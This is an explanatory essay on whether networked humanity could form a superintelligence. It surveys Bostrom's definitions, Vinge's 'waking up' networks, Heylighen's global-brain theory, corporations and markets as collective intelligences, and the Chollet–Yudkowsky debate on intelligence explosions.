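# Could connected human intelligence become a superintelligence?

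## What the question asks

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Most people who write about the idea have a computer program in mind, but people might also form a superintelligence if they could connect closely enough to think together. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, suggested that computer networks and their users might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.

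An aircraft company can design an airliner, though no employee could design one alone. No one person knows enough about engines, wings, software and safety law to do it, or would live long enough to finish the work. Judged by its products, the company is far more capable than any person in it. But nobody can talk with the company as they could with a brilliant engineer. A spokesperson's answers come from one person's thinking, helped by whatever colleagues worked out beforehand.

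In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Bostrom argued that companies and the scientific community do not qualify, because they are not intellects and because they perform much worse than a single brain in many fields: "you can't have a real-time conversation with 'the scientific community'". The definition does allow a superintelligence to be spread out, for example across an ensemble of networked computers. Bostrom's two objections are separate, since a group might overcome its weak spots and still not be an intellect.

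### What a group can be good at

Thomas Malone, who studies organisations at MIT, told strategy+business that collective intelligence means "groups of individuals acting together in ways that seem intelligent". This broad definition covers armies, companies, countries and families, none of which needs a computer. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the example of ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one therapist but give no patient better advice. Collective intelligence in a strong form exists only when a group does better than its best member alone, as when a trivia team answers questions that no member could have answered individually.

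*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises the three forms of superintelligence that the book distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot, and it need not be faster than a person.

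The aircraft company comes closest to the collective form, but Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for a system that vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general domains. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* makes the same distinction. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone because the job can be divided into pieces that people can handle, but it will never write an operating system in one minute, however many people it hires.

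Groups are good at dividing work, so they gain less on tasks that are hard to divide. The reading-group guide gives the example of finding a fact on the internet quickly. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only slightly faster than one. Organisations are also slower than their members. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can react at once, but the chain that owns the shop responds only through procedures and incentives it set up earlier, perhaps by months or years.

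Bostrom holds that these differences matter less in the long run, because a superintelligence of any form could eventually develop the technology to create the others. Wilks (2019), in a lecture on the dangers of AI, called that an odd conclusion. It calls for care here because connected humanity might well *build* a superintelligence, as it builds airliners, and that is a different claim from saying that it might *be* one.

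### Compared with whom?

Whether a group counts as a superintelligence depends heavily on whom it must outperform. Bostrom's 1998 definition used the best human brains as the comparison. The 2014 version, which the survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes, requires an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all domains of interest, but doesn't specify the best humans. The aircraft company fails under both definitions because, although it outperforms individuals at making airliners, it does worse at conversation and at playing strong chess with one second a move.

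To count as a *collective* superintelligence, a system has to outperform existing groups as well as existing people, so no present-day company or research field qualifies, however impressive. Bostrom ties this bar to the early twenty-first century and grants that, against a Pleistocene baseline, humanity today could already pass for something approaching superintelligence. It is strange for a threshold to depend on the period chosen for comparison. Humanity may have crossed it long ago, without anyone noticing when, if the important event is getting far beyond individual people. If the important event is instead getting far beyond everything else that exists at the time, the label describes a lead over rivals more than a level of intelligence.

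*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, specifies in much more detail what a superintelligence must outperform. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and culture of 2010. It must also be faster, by a factor of perhaps ten or more. For a group of 20,000 experts, this means surpassing the results of 200,000 person-years of skilled labour in about one year. ASI must do this across virtually all tasks, which excludes programs like AlphaGo that are superhuman only at one board game.

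Fixing the technology at 2010 keeps the standard for human performance from rising as tools improve. At the extreme, without a cutoff, a team of experts could pass any test by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter test, on which a system counts as ASI only if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They decided against it, partly because people would still have to direct such a system towards results they find worthwhile.

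This definition makes a human collective the standard that a superintelligence must beat. The group to beat is roughly the engineers of a large aircraft maker working for a decade; Genewein and colleagues mention large corporations and entire specialised research fields as the right size. They wrote the definition for artificial systems, and they allow that a single ASI might consist of millions of instances running in parallel, so a system made of many parts can qualify. But it is hard to see how a network of ordinary people could qualify just by working together well, because the definition already assumes good coordination in the human group it has to beat. The network would need far more than tens of thousands of people, or tools that did not exist in 2010, most obviously AI.

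Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) raise a more radical objection to yardsticks in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They argue that nobody knows quite what "human scale" means, because human intelligence is already a collective property. An engineer's ability, for example, depends on mathematics learned from textbooks and on a language that other people invented. Genewein and colleagues concede some of this when they list education and textbooks among the things that raise human performance. Comparison still has a point, because one can take people as they are, schooling included, and ask whether a group of them does better than its best member. But the bare individual is not a natural zero point from which to measure everything else.

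### Capability, feedback and unity

The idea of connected humanity "waking up" combines three claims that need separate evidence. The philosopher David Thorstad has separated similar claims about AI. The singularity hypothesis is that machines will be able to improve their own intelligence, that this intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate, and that there will be a fundamental break in human history. In both cases, someone could accept the first claim and reject the other two.

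One question is whether a connected group can be superhumanly capable, whichever measure is used. Capability here means only the ability to solve problems. Bostrom points out that a society with greater collective intelligence, as his 2014 book defines it, is not necessarily better off or even wiser.

Another question is whether each gain in the group's intelligence would help produce the next. For machines, the idea goes back to I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates the book of the same name, describes the result as an intelligence explosion, a cycle in which each round of improvement is faster than the last. The same essay lists ways to raise the intelligence of human groups, including peer review, the patent system, a larger population and better communication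 tools. Each of these could be a one-off gain. For feedback to occur, people who communicate better would have to invent the next improvement sooner than they otherwise would have, and the same would have to hold for each later improvement. The argument doesn't mention software, so anyone who expects an explosion from AI but not from companies needs a reason for the difference. Bostrom's essay offers a possible reason, which is that a copied program starts with everything its predecessor knew, unlike a newly hired engineer.

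The remaining question is whether the result would be one entity. In a passage quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s* *Superintelligence*, Bostrom contrasts an internet that serves a "loosely integrated collective superintelligence" with one that has become "a virtual skull" for a unified super-intellect. Both would be superhumanly capable, but only the second would be one mind. The result could also be one entity in a political sense. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses "singleton" for a world order in which a single agency makes decisions at the highest level and can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A world government could be a singleton without being a mind, and a unified mind would not qualify if it had powerful rivals.

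The answers can therefore come in almost any combination. Science might become vastly more capable while still being made up of many people who disagree with one another. A small committee can decide as one body without being any smarter than its chair. A new search tool might make everyone who uses it more effective once, without leading to further gains.

### How growth can speed up

The question about feedback is partly a question about rates. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the doubling time stays constant. In hyperbolic growth the percentage itself rises as the quantity gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose that a quantity needs ten years to double from 1 to 2 in every case:

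| Doubling | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 2 to 4 | 20 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 4 to 8 | 40 years | 10 years | 2.5 years |
| 8 to 16 | 80 years | 10 years | 1.25 years |
| Total | 150 years | 40 years | 18.75 years |

A comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an essay about long-run growth, gives a single equation that covers all of these: *g* = *s* × *y*^*B*. Here *y* is the size of the thing that grows, *g* is its proportional growth rate and *s* is a constant. The exponent *B* determines the shape of the curve. If *B* is 0, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, doubling the size also doubles the growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long, as in the last column of the table. If *B* is −1, growth is linear. In general, each doubling takes 2^(−*B*) times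 as long as the previous one, so doubling times shrink whenever *B* is above zero.

In the hyperbolic column, the doubling times 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on add up to 20 years, so the quantity doubles infinitely many times and becomes infinite at year 20. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Real quantities do not reach it. Genewein and colleagues observe that frictions in finite systems typically lower the growth rate long before then, which produces an S-shaped curve.

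World population is the famous example. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to it, in which the population at any date equals a constant divided by the number of years left until the singularity. The fit was extremely accurate for the years 1 to 1958, according to *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*. Von Foerster's group, evidently joking, put the date of infinite population at Friday, 13 November 2026, which has now passed. Population stopped following the curve within a decade of its publication. The growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, according to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*.

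Growth can be fast without accelerating. If an economy went from growing 3% a year to a steady 10%, it would double about every seven years instead of every twenty-three, but the doubling time would then stay constant. Exponential growth involves some feedback, as compound interest does, but a true singularity requires doubling times that keep shrinking. Genewein and colleagues note that people often use the word "singularity" for any very rapid take-off.

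It also matters whether ability is growing or only the resources behind it. Genewein and colleagues point out that if each further step in ability takes exponentially more computing power, exponential growth in computing produces only linear progress. The same could happen in a human network. The number of people online, or of messages between them, might keep doubling while the number of hard problems they solve barely increases.

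### The positions

People who have thought about connected intelligence mostly hold one of three views. The global-brain view is that connected humanity and its information technology are becoming one superintelligent system. Schneider (2024) opens a published lecture with a passage that expresses this hope and foresees an "all-human cerebrum" with no single location. The plural view, held by Evans and colleagues, is that intelligence is already collective and will keep growing as a society of many minds, much as a city grows, without ever becoming a single mind. The better-minds view is that superintelligence requires individual minds better than human ones, which no number of ordinary people can replace. AISafety.info gives the example that Einstein invented general relativity, but ten thousand average physicists probably would not have.

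## The case that connected humanity will become one superintelligent mind

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) named four ways technology might produce superhuman intelligence. Computers could become superhumanly intelligent. Large networks, together with their users, could "wake up". Interfaces between people and computers could become so close that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists could find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

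These dates were based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which every route except the biological one depends on. Vinge used "Singularity" to mean the point when minds more intelligent than humans take over invention and set off an intelligence explosion.

Vinge discussed networks as a form of intelligence amplification, which means improving human thinking with tools instead of building a separate artificial mind. He counted every improvement in finding information or passing it on as a gain over natural intelligence. This approach could well be easier than AI, because engineers would be extending a mind that already works, without first having to understand it. Vinge suggested entering teams of people and computers in chess tournaments. He also suggested software for meetings that would separate people's expertise from their egos, so that the group worked as a "combination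 organism".

The internet was the fastest-moving project, and Vinge thought it might bring about the Singularity before anything else did. As evidence, Vinge cited Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. Vinge believed that the computer systems of the day would have broken down under their own complexity without the help that administrators got from this "group mind". Usenet is a good example of people solving problems together, but administrators can answer one another's questions without forming a single mind, and Vinge did not explain what would turn such a network into one. In the original essay, networks wake up as one "entity", while in a slightly different version, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), they wake up as "entities". Vinge gave no reason for expecting either one or several.

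In a talk seventeen years later, *The Technological Singularity* (2010), Vinge kept the same dates and still listed "Computer Networks plus Humanity" as a route. He also pointed out that the number of people can't exceed a few billion, however good the networks are, while the machines have much more room to grow. If most of the growth comes from the machines, the outcome will increasingly resemble an AI with people connected to it.

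### From Spencer to the noosphere

The comparison between a society and a living body goes back at least to Aristotle. Francis Heylighen, who studies cybernetics (control and communication in complex systems) at the Free University of Brussels, traces its history in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*. In the late nineteenth century, the philosopher Herbert Spencer argued that a society is an organism because it grows, becomes more complex as it does, and has parts that come to depend on one another. But he made an exception for the mind, because an animal's consciousness sits in a small part of its body, while a society's is spread through all its members, who remain separate individuals.

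Later writers tried to remove this exception. In 1938 the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent encyclopaedia that a large staff would keep up to date and anyone on Earth could consult. He expected shared knowledge to produce a shared purpose, and eventually peace. His encyclopaedia would be closer to a memory than to a mind, since it wouldn't make decisions.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, held that consciousness increases as living things become more complex and their parts more connected. He considered the human brain the highest point so far and expected the next stage to be the noosphere, a worldwide network of thought and communication that would join people in a "super-consciousness".

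The physicist Peter Russell introduced the phrase "global brain" in the early 1980s. Gottfried Mayer-Kress, a complexity theorist, then argued that complex systems jump to a new level of organisation once they have enough parts in close enough contact, and that the world would soon have ten billion people, as many as there are neurons in a brain. Heylighen calls this a coarse analogy and notes that the usual estimate for the brain is now 100 billion neurons. More seriously, Heylighen objects that nobody in this tradition had explained how or why a new level would appear.

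### Heylighen's mechanism

Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, tried to supply the missing steps. A superorganism is an organism whose parts are themselves organisms, such as an ant colony. Heylighen starts with the division of labour. Someone who lives near fruit trees might trade fruit for meat, get better at growing fruit, attract more customers and so specialise further. Specialists depend on others for everything they no longer make. Suppliers also adapt to what customers will pay for, so the parts of an economy come to fit together more tightly without anyone planning it.

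Technology then reduces friction, Heylighen's word for whatever slows the movement of goods, people and information. With less friction, a chain of collisions between billiard balls continues for longer before it stops. In the same way, a poor harvest in one country can now affect production in a second, the stock market in a third and jobs in a fourth. Lower friction also lets organisations outsource work to specialists, as when a hospital hires a cleaning firm. But epidemics, computer viruses and financial panics spread more easily too.

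Heylighen argues that lower friction puts pressure on society to gather and process more information. When animals evolved a circulatory system, it carried microbes as well as nutrients, and white blood cells evolved in response. For similar reasons, a society with little friction needs a better "nervous system" for handling information. This need does not guarantee that one will develop in time, and Heylighen adds that society must first avoid short-term catastrophes.

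The nervous system would learn roughly as a brain does. Neurons that fire in close succession become more strongly connected, according to a rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. Heylighen proposed treating web pages like neurons. If many people read page B soon after page A, software strengthens the link from A to B, and links that few people use weaken and may disappear. A program can then answer a vague query by starting from the pages that match it and following the strongest links. In a prototype that Heylighen built with Johan Bollen, the words "building", "work" and "paper" brought up "office". So software can learn associations from the habits of many users without any of them trying to teach it, although almost any of those users could have thought of "office" too.

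Nobody would be in charge of this system. Markets already work this way. When a good becomes scarce, its price rises, producers make more of it, and the price falls again. This feedback keeps supply close to demand, much as shivering and sweating keep body temperature steady. Search engines can similarly treat a web page as authoritative if other authoritative pages link to it.

The final step is what Valentin Turchin, a Russian-American computer scientist, called a metasystem transition, in which a new level of control emerges over units that used to act independently. The analogy is to the origin of multicellular life, when separate cells became parts of one body. Turchin described the evolution of the nervous system as a series of such transitions, from simple reflexes to complex reflexes, then learning, then thinking. In 2007, Heylighen believed the internet was on the verge of learning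 and thinking.

### The whole argument

Combined with Vinge's idea that intelligence speeds up its own growth, the argument has six premises. Each needs a different kind of evidence.

1. Communication keeps getting cheaper and faster, and it connects more and more of humanity. Figures on costs and internet use can confirm this.
2. As friction falls, people and organisations specialise more and depend more on one another. Records of trade and employment bear on this.
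3. A network that strengthens its useful links can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. Testing this takes comparisons between groups and their best members, and experiments that vary who is connected to whom.
4. Accelerating progress and growing connectivity reinforce each other, because better collective thinking produces better technology, which connects people more closely. The evidence would have to show shrinking doubling times in discovery or output, and not only in the number of messages people send.
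5. Units that depend on one another heavily enough come under a shared system of control that keeps cheating in check. Here the evidence must come from human societies, because people may not behave as cells do.
6. The resulting system is one mind, with judgements and aims of its own. This needs evidence that the group thinks or wants something as a whole, beyond what its members think and want.

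If all six are true, connected humanity will become one superintelligent mind. If only the last is false, the result is an extremely capable society of separate people.

The idea of an explosion comes from the claim that technology and connection reinforce each other. P2P Foundation's *From Ephemeralization and Stigmergy to the Global Brain* quotes a summary of Heylighen's position in which more powerful technology produces ever larger and faster flows of goods and information around the world. To explain how connection in turn advances technology, Heylighen writes in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* that new collective insights once took decades to develop, while global media let ideas spread and evolve in hours. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is a related claim about technology in general.

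Heylighen calls progress both exponential and ever accelerating, but the two are different. Heylighen describes Moore's law as a doubling of processor speed every eighteen months. That growth is exponential, but it would not amount to an explosion because its doubling time is fixed.

### How far people resemble cells

Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes. A liver cell has no descendants outside the body, so it gains no lasting benefit by taking resources from its neighbours. Cancer cells do this, and they usually die with the body they destroy. But people have different genes, raise their own children, compete for jobs and status, and can leave a group that treats them badly.

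Heylighen grants much of this. The 2007 paper likens human society more to sponges and slime moulds, whose cells can survive alone, than to an animal. Heylighen also notes that people can change occupation, whereas cells tend to specialise early and permanently. In the later history, Heylighen concludes that humanity is not yet a superorganism. The main obstacle is free riders, who enjoy the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Transitions like the one to multicellular life are rare because cooperators need protection from exploitation.

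Heylighen and the social scientist Donald Campbell proposed that culture can provide this protection. A free rider is usually alone in the group and faces strong pressure to conform, and groups with more cooperative rules then outcompete the rest. The evolutionary theorist John Stewart argued that even selfish rulers have reason to protect a community from theft and internal conflict, because a warlord who only plunders it will lose out to rivals.

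Both accounts plausibly explain how cooperation spread from villages to states, but they depend on competition between groups, and a single worldwide society would have no rival. Nothing outside it would eliminate bad rules or remove a ruler who exploited everyone. Heylighen's account of trade avoids this problem, because suppliers and customers adapt to one another without an outside competitor. But a factory can profit from selling what customers want even if it also poisons a river, and Heylighen accepts that governments have to correct such failures.

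Countries might also refuse to join, or form rival blocs. Heylighen thinks this is unlikely to last. North Korea and communist Albania fell behind after they cut themselves off, and the Soviet bloc fell behind the capitalist one. He argues that small differences in the speed of development grow until the weaker side has to open up. He may be right, but his argument relies heavily on the Cold War and assumes that progress is accelerating, which is disputed.

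In *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, Ronfeldt objects that writers on superorganisms concentrate on finding a society's organs, when they could learn more from its forms of organisation. Heylighen, for example, matches sewers with excretion and reporters with sense organs. The same comparisons could be made for any large town, and they wouldn't show whether the town has a mind.

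Comparing people with neurons is also difficult because a neuron passes on signals without understanding them, while a person can interpret a message, disagree with it or lie about it. A network of people may therefore be able to do things that an equal number of neurons could not. But the people in it are already intelligent, so the network's intelligence is weaker evidence of a new mind than a brain's intelligence would be. People also exchange information with society far more slowly than the parts of a brain do with one another. Heylighen expected wearable computers, and eventually direct links to the brain, to narrow the gap.

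### Would integration make people less free?

The comparison of people to cells has an unpleasant political history. The Roman consul Menenius Agrippa used it to pacify rebellious plebeians, telling them that if the hands rose against the other organs, the whole body would die. Later critics linked it to totalitarian states.

Heylighen replies that integration can make individuals more autonomous. He relies on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, by which a controller must have at least as much variety in its responses as the system it controls. No central authority could match the variety of a whole society, so it must leave most decisions to society's parts. Hospital managers, for example, need to check that the rooms are clean, but they can leave the methods to the cleaning firm. Common rules can also create freedom. Drivers can travel safely almost anywhere because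 they all give up the choice of which side of the road to use.

Principia Cybernetica Web adds that if everybody made the same choices, the global brain would be no smarter than a single person. An ant colony would starve if every ant followed existing trails, because some have to wander off to find new food.

This is a good answer to the fear of a hive in which everyone thinks alike. It is less reassuring about freedom in general, because the cleaners choose how to clean but not what needs doing. Heylighen writes that organisations will have more say over how they perform their functions but will depend more on society to determine which functions are in demand.

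The reply also makes it harder to believe in a single mind. If the network is intelligent because its members judge independently and disagree, it has no obvious view of its own. Heylighen, the leading theorist of the global brain, denies in the FAQ that it is an autonomous entity. Its goals would be humanity's goals, including one user's taste for early jazz and another's for baroque music, and Heylighen considers the market the best comparison. Few people think a market has a mind, however well it sets prices, so on this point Heylighen claims less than the full argument requires.

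### What the view predicted

Heylighen wrote in 2007 that one failed prediction should not be enough to reject the model, but several would be sufficient ground to abandon it. Most of the predicted developments were to take place within ten to twenty years, a period that is now nearly over.

The most distinctive prediction was that the web would reorganise its own links. In *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, Heylighen expected software agents and associative learning to turn the web into an intelligent network with simple access to all human knowledge. According to the FAQ, the main difficulty was that separate servers would need a common standard for sharing data about how people move between pages. No such standard came into general use. Heylighen had considered using a huge central database, like those of search engines, but dismissed it as probably only a short-term solution. That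 approach has lasted, and search engines, online shops and social networks each learn from their users in their own databases.

The recommendations therefore work much as Heylighen hoped, but large companies hold the personal profiles and decide what the software should promote. The FAQ had forecast that dominant corporations would lose influence over the network and that profiles would stay on users' own computers.

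In the later history, Heylighen reported mixed results. The semantic web, a plan to label online information so that programs could reason about it, had proved much harder than expected, mostly because people could not agree on strict categories. Wikipedia had done far better, with more than three million articles in English by 2010. It relies on stigmergy, a form of coordination in which the traces of one person's work prompt others to continue it. For example, one editor sees an incomplete article and adds a paragraph, which another then corrects. Wikipedia is strong evidence that a huge, loosely organised group can produce something that no member could produce alone. Heylighen judged it close to the world memory that Wells imagined, but far from an active, autonomous global brain.

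Heylighen also expected the web to become highly intelligent without sophisticated AI. The FAQ describes a collective memory that could answer questions "however unusual or vaguely formulated". Chatbots now answer such questions, and much of their knowledge comes from text that millions of people put online. But they are AI models that companies trained at great expense, and their answers do not come from links that readers strengthened by browsing.

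Heylighen's later work allows for this outcome. The abstract of a 2013 article, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, states that superhuman intelligence will be spread across all people and artefacts, not concentrated in a single AI. *The Global Brain as a model of the future information society* (Heylighen and Lenartowicz, 2017) defines the global brain as the distributed intelligence that emerges from "all human and technological agents" interacting over the internet. A world in which AI systems do most of the thinking could satisfy that definition, which makes the view harder to refute. But such a world would not show that connecting *people* had produced the superintelligence.

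Some of the practical forecasts did worse. Heylighen imagined automated tunnels that would deliver goods to people's basements, but vans still make most home deliveries. In March 2007 Heylighen suggested that global communication networks might explain the low inflation and stable growth of the time, and predicted better control over the economy in the long term. A severe financial crisis followed the next year. In the same paper, Heylighen had also warned that lower friction makes runaway booms and busts more dangerous, and the crisis fits that warning much better than the forecast.

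Of Heylighen's predictions, a global consensus about values and standards bears most directly on unity. He reasoned that people already share most basic values, and that they tend to adopt whichever of several equally good options they meet most often. With fast worldwide communication, one option should soon drive out the others. *Collective Consciousness Supported by the Web* (2021) describes a danger in this kind of process: ideas circulating online may settle into a pattern too resistant to new information. People could then agree with one another but be unable to correct a shared mistake.

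Connected humanity has found it hard to agree. P2P Foundation's *Noospheric Consciousness*, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, describes the worldwide discussion of the disease as an example of the global brain "consciously attending" to something, while tuberculosis remained in the background. The discussion showed that billions of people can turn to one subject at the same time, but they argued over masks, vaccines and lockdowns for years.

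## The case that intelligence is already collective and will stay plural

People who hold the plural view agree with Heylighen that thinking happens across many people and their tools, but they don't expect these to fuse into a single mind. They think superhuman intelligence has existed for centuries in markets, companies and governments, which have always consisted of many minds with different aims. They expect AI to add new members to this society of minds.

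### Markets and bureaucracies

Danzig (2022) argues in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* that markets and bureaucracies are already artificial intelligences. People invented both because a single mind can't find patterns in very large amounts of information. Like computers, they work by ignoring most of reality. A computer handles only bits, a market only prices, and a bureaucracy only what fits on its forms. This lets them work on a huge scale, but it also explains why they can lack common sense. A benefits office may turn away someone in obvious need because the form has no box for their situation.

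Danzig doesn't define intelligence strictly. People tend to call a system intelligent when it takes in information and produces something more valuable, such as a decision, by a process they can't follow. Once they can follow it, they call it mere computation. Stock markets fit this description because enormous efforts to predict them have mostly failed. But opacity is a weak criterion, because if economists learned to predict share prices, the market would seem less intelligent even though it was no worse at setting them.

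In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) explain more precisely how an institution can use knowledge that none of its members has. One of their examples is the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of the price mechanism. If frost ruins part of the coffee harvest, the price of coffee rises and people around the world buy less of it, though few have heard about the frost. The price sums up what thousands of growers and traders know. Similarly, elections summarize opinions, and government statistics summarize economic activity.

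These summaries can leave out information that matters a great deal. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building.

Farrell and colleagues do not claim that a market has a mind. Prices and elections have something to summarise only because individual people observe the world, revise their beliefs and form new goals. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi deny that markets or bureaucracies have anything like intentions. They prefer the economic historian Brad DeLong's phrase "anthology intelligence", meaning many people's ability to apply accumulated knowledge together to large projects. In their view, the Singularity began two centuries ago, with the Industrial Revolution.

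The computer scientist Kuipers (2012) disagrees with them about intentions. Kuipers considers a robot takeover very unlikely but argues that corporations are artificial intelligent agents that already share the planet with people, and that people need to work out what rights and duties corporations should have. People in this camp agree that institutions can outperform individuals but disagree about whether institutions can have intentions.

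### Is a corporation a superintelligence?

If a corporation is an agent and outperforms individuals, it may already seem to be a superintelligence. The post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* makes this case for organisations in general, and counts their computers as part of them. Economists routinely model organisations as having preferences, and organisations are often very effective at getting what they prefer. The post follows a discussion with Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI risk and thought that organisations shouldn't count because they are less versatile than people.

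Bostrom made much the same objection in 1998, when he pointed out that nobody can have a conversation with the scientific community. The objection is somewhat weaker now, because a company that connects a chatbot to its internal documents can come much closer to answering questions as a single speaker, although the AI then does much of the thinking.

Problems that nobody knows how to divide are a more serious difficulty. A reader's comment on AISafety.info's article about corporations distinguishes people who merely work in parallel from people whose work is well organised. The reader suggests that many ordinary minds, organised cleverly enough, could together carry out the reasoning of one greater mind, though it is unclear how far this could go. Brains are some reason for optimism, since they understand physics although their neurons understand nothing. But nobody knows how to break the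 invention of general relativity into steps that average physicists could each perform, and anyone who worked out the steps might have to understand the theory already.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in the institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that human brains combine inefficiently, presumably because speech carries so little information between them. His evidence is a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, with four chess masters leading them.

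The game is a good warning against judging a group's intelligence by adding up that of its members. But it was only one game, and Kasparov wasn't on the team. The team may still have played better than its best member would have alone, which is all that the strong form of collective intelligence requires.

In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander grants that corporations and future AIs are both "non-human optimizers", which relentlessly pursue a goal such as money. But he still thinks a very smart computer would be different from a corporation. Evolution is also an optimizer, since it favours whatever reproduces best, yet it can't plan a single step ahead. Similarly, a corporation may pursue its goal as single-mindedly as an AI without having anything like the AI's ability to think.

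### Chollet and Chiang on self-improvement

The plural view also bears on Good's idea that machines could design ever better machines, which is the feedback that an intelligence explosion requires. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, argued against Good's idea in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, which Yudkowsky's reply quotes at length.

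Chollet argues that no brain has general intelligence and that each is specialized for the life of its own species, whether octopus or human. He says people also depend heavily on their surroundings. He writes that children who grow up in the wild can't learn language when they return to society, and that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. If brains mattered most, he argues, people with extremely high IQs would have extraordinary power over the world, but he sees no sign that they do.

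On this view, most of what has improved over the centuries is outside the brain, in books, mathematics, tools and computers. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) uses "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" for the broader ability to solve problems, for example with the help of technology. In these terms, Chollet claims that what people achieve depends mostly on techne, and that techne belongs to civilisation. No single person could build a superhuman AI. If one appears, countless people over many generations will have built it. Chollet concludes that a single AI, like a single person, could not design something greater than itself.

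Civilisation, by contrast, has been improving itself for a long time, because better tools help people to make better tools. Yet Chollet argues that progress has been roughly linear. Physics, for example, arguably advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. When one part of a system speeds up, other parts hold it back. As knowledge grows, researchers have to train for longer and specialise more narrowly, and the need to communicate between parts of the system also slows progress.

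The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang reached a similar conclusion in a 2021 New Yorker essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. According to de Vries's *Until Its Time Comes*, Chiang thinks recursive self-improvement happens to human civilisation as a whole and not to individuals. De Vries mostly agrees but rejects the essay's conclusion about computers. Chiang also has a more political reason for doubting stories about runaway machines. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, quotes him as saying that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it against people.

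Chollet aimed this argument at AI, but it applies just as much to an intelligence explosion from connected humans. The telegraph, the telephone and the internet each connected more people, but if Chollet is right that progress is linear, none of them made discovery accelerate.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay almost paragraph by paragraph. Chollet had argued that general intelligence doesn't exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and thought it didn't help find the limits of AI.

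Yudkowsky explains why with a coin of unknown bias. If it has landed heads *M* times and tails *N* times, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about two-thirds. The rule is useless if past tosses reveal nothing about future ones, but it can learn any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always puts the chance of heads at 73%. A person is more general still, and would notice if heads and tails alternated. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible universe, including those with no patterns to learn. In the actual universe, some minds can solve a far wider range of problems than others.

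Yudkowsky also rejects the inference from people with high IQs, because all humans have nearly the same kind of brain. Someone who had studied only chimpanzees could have used the same inference to conclude that nobody would ever walk on the Moon.

His most direct challenge to Chollet is AlphaGo Zero. Generations of people had built up the art of Go by playing, teaching and recording games, and this program surpassed all of them in three days by playing against itself. So a single system can sometimes far exceed civilisation's best efforts. Chollet's defenders can answer that civilisation built AlphaGo Zero, and that Go has simple rules and a clear winner, which lets a program practise endlessly inside a computer.

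People who make this case can no longer say, as Chollet did in 2017, that AI systems are good only at extremely narrow tasks. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI work ranging from a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow to translating 500,000 lines of software into another programming language in under two weeks.

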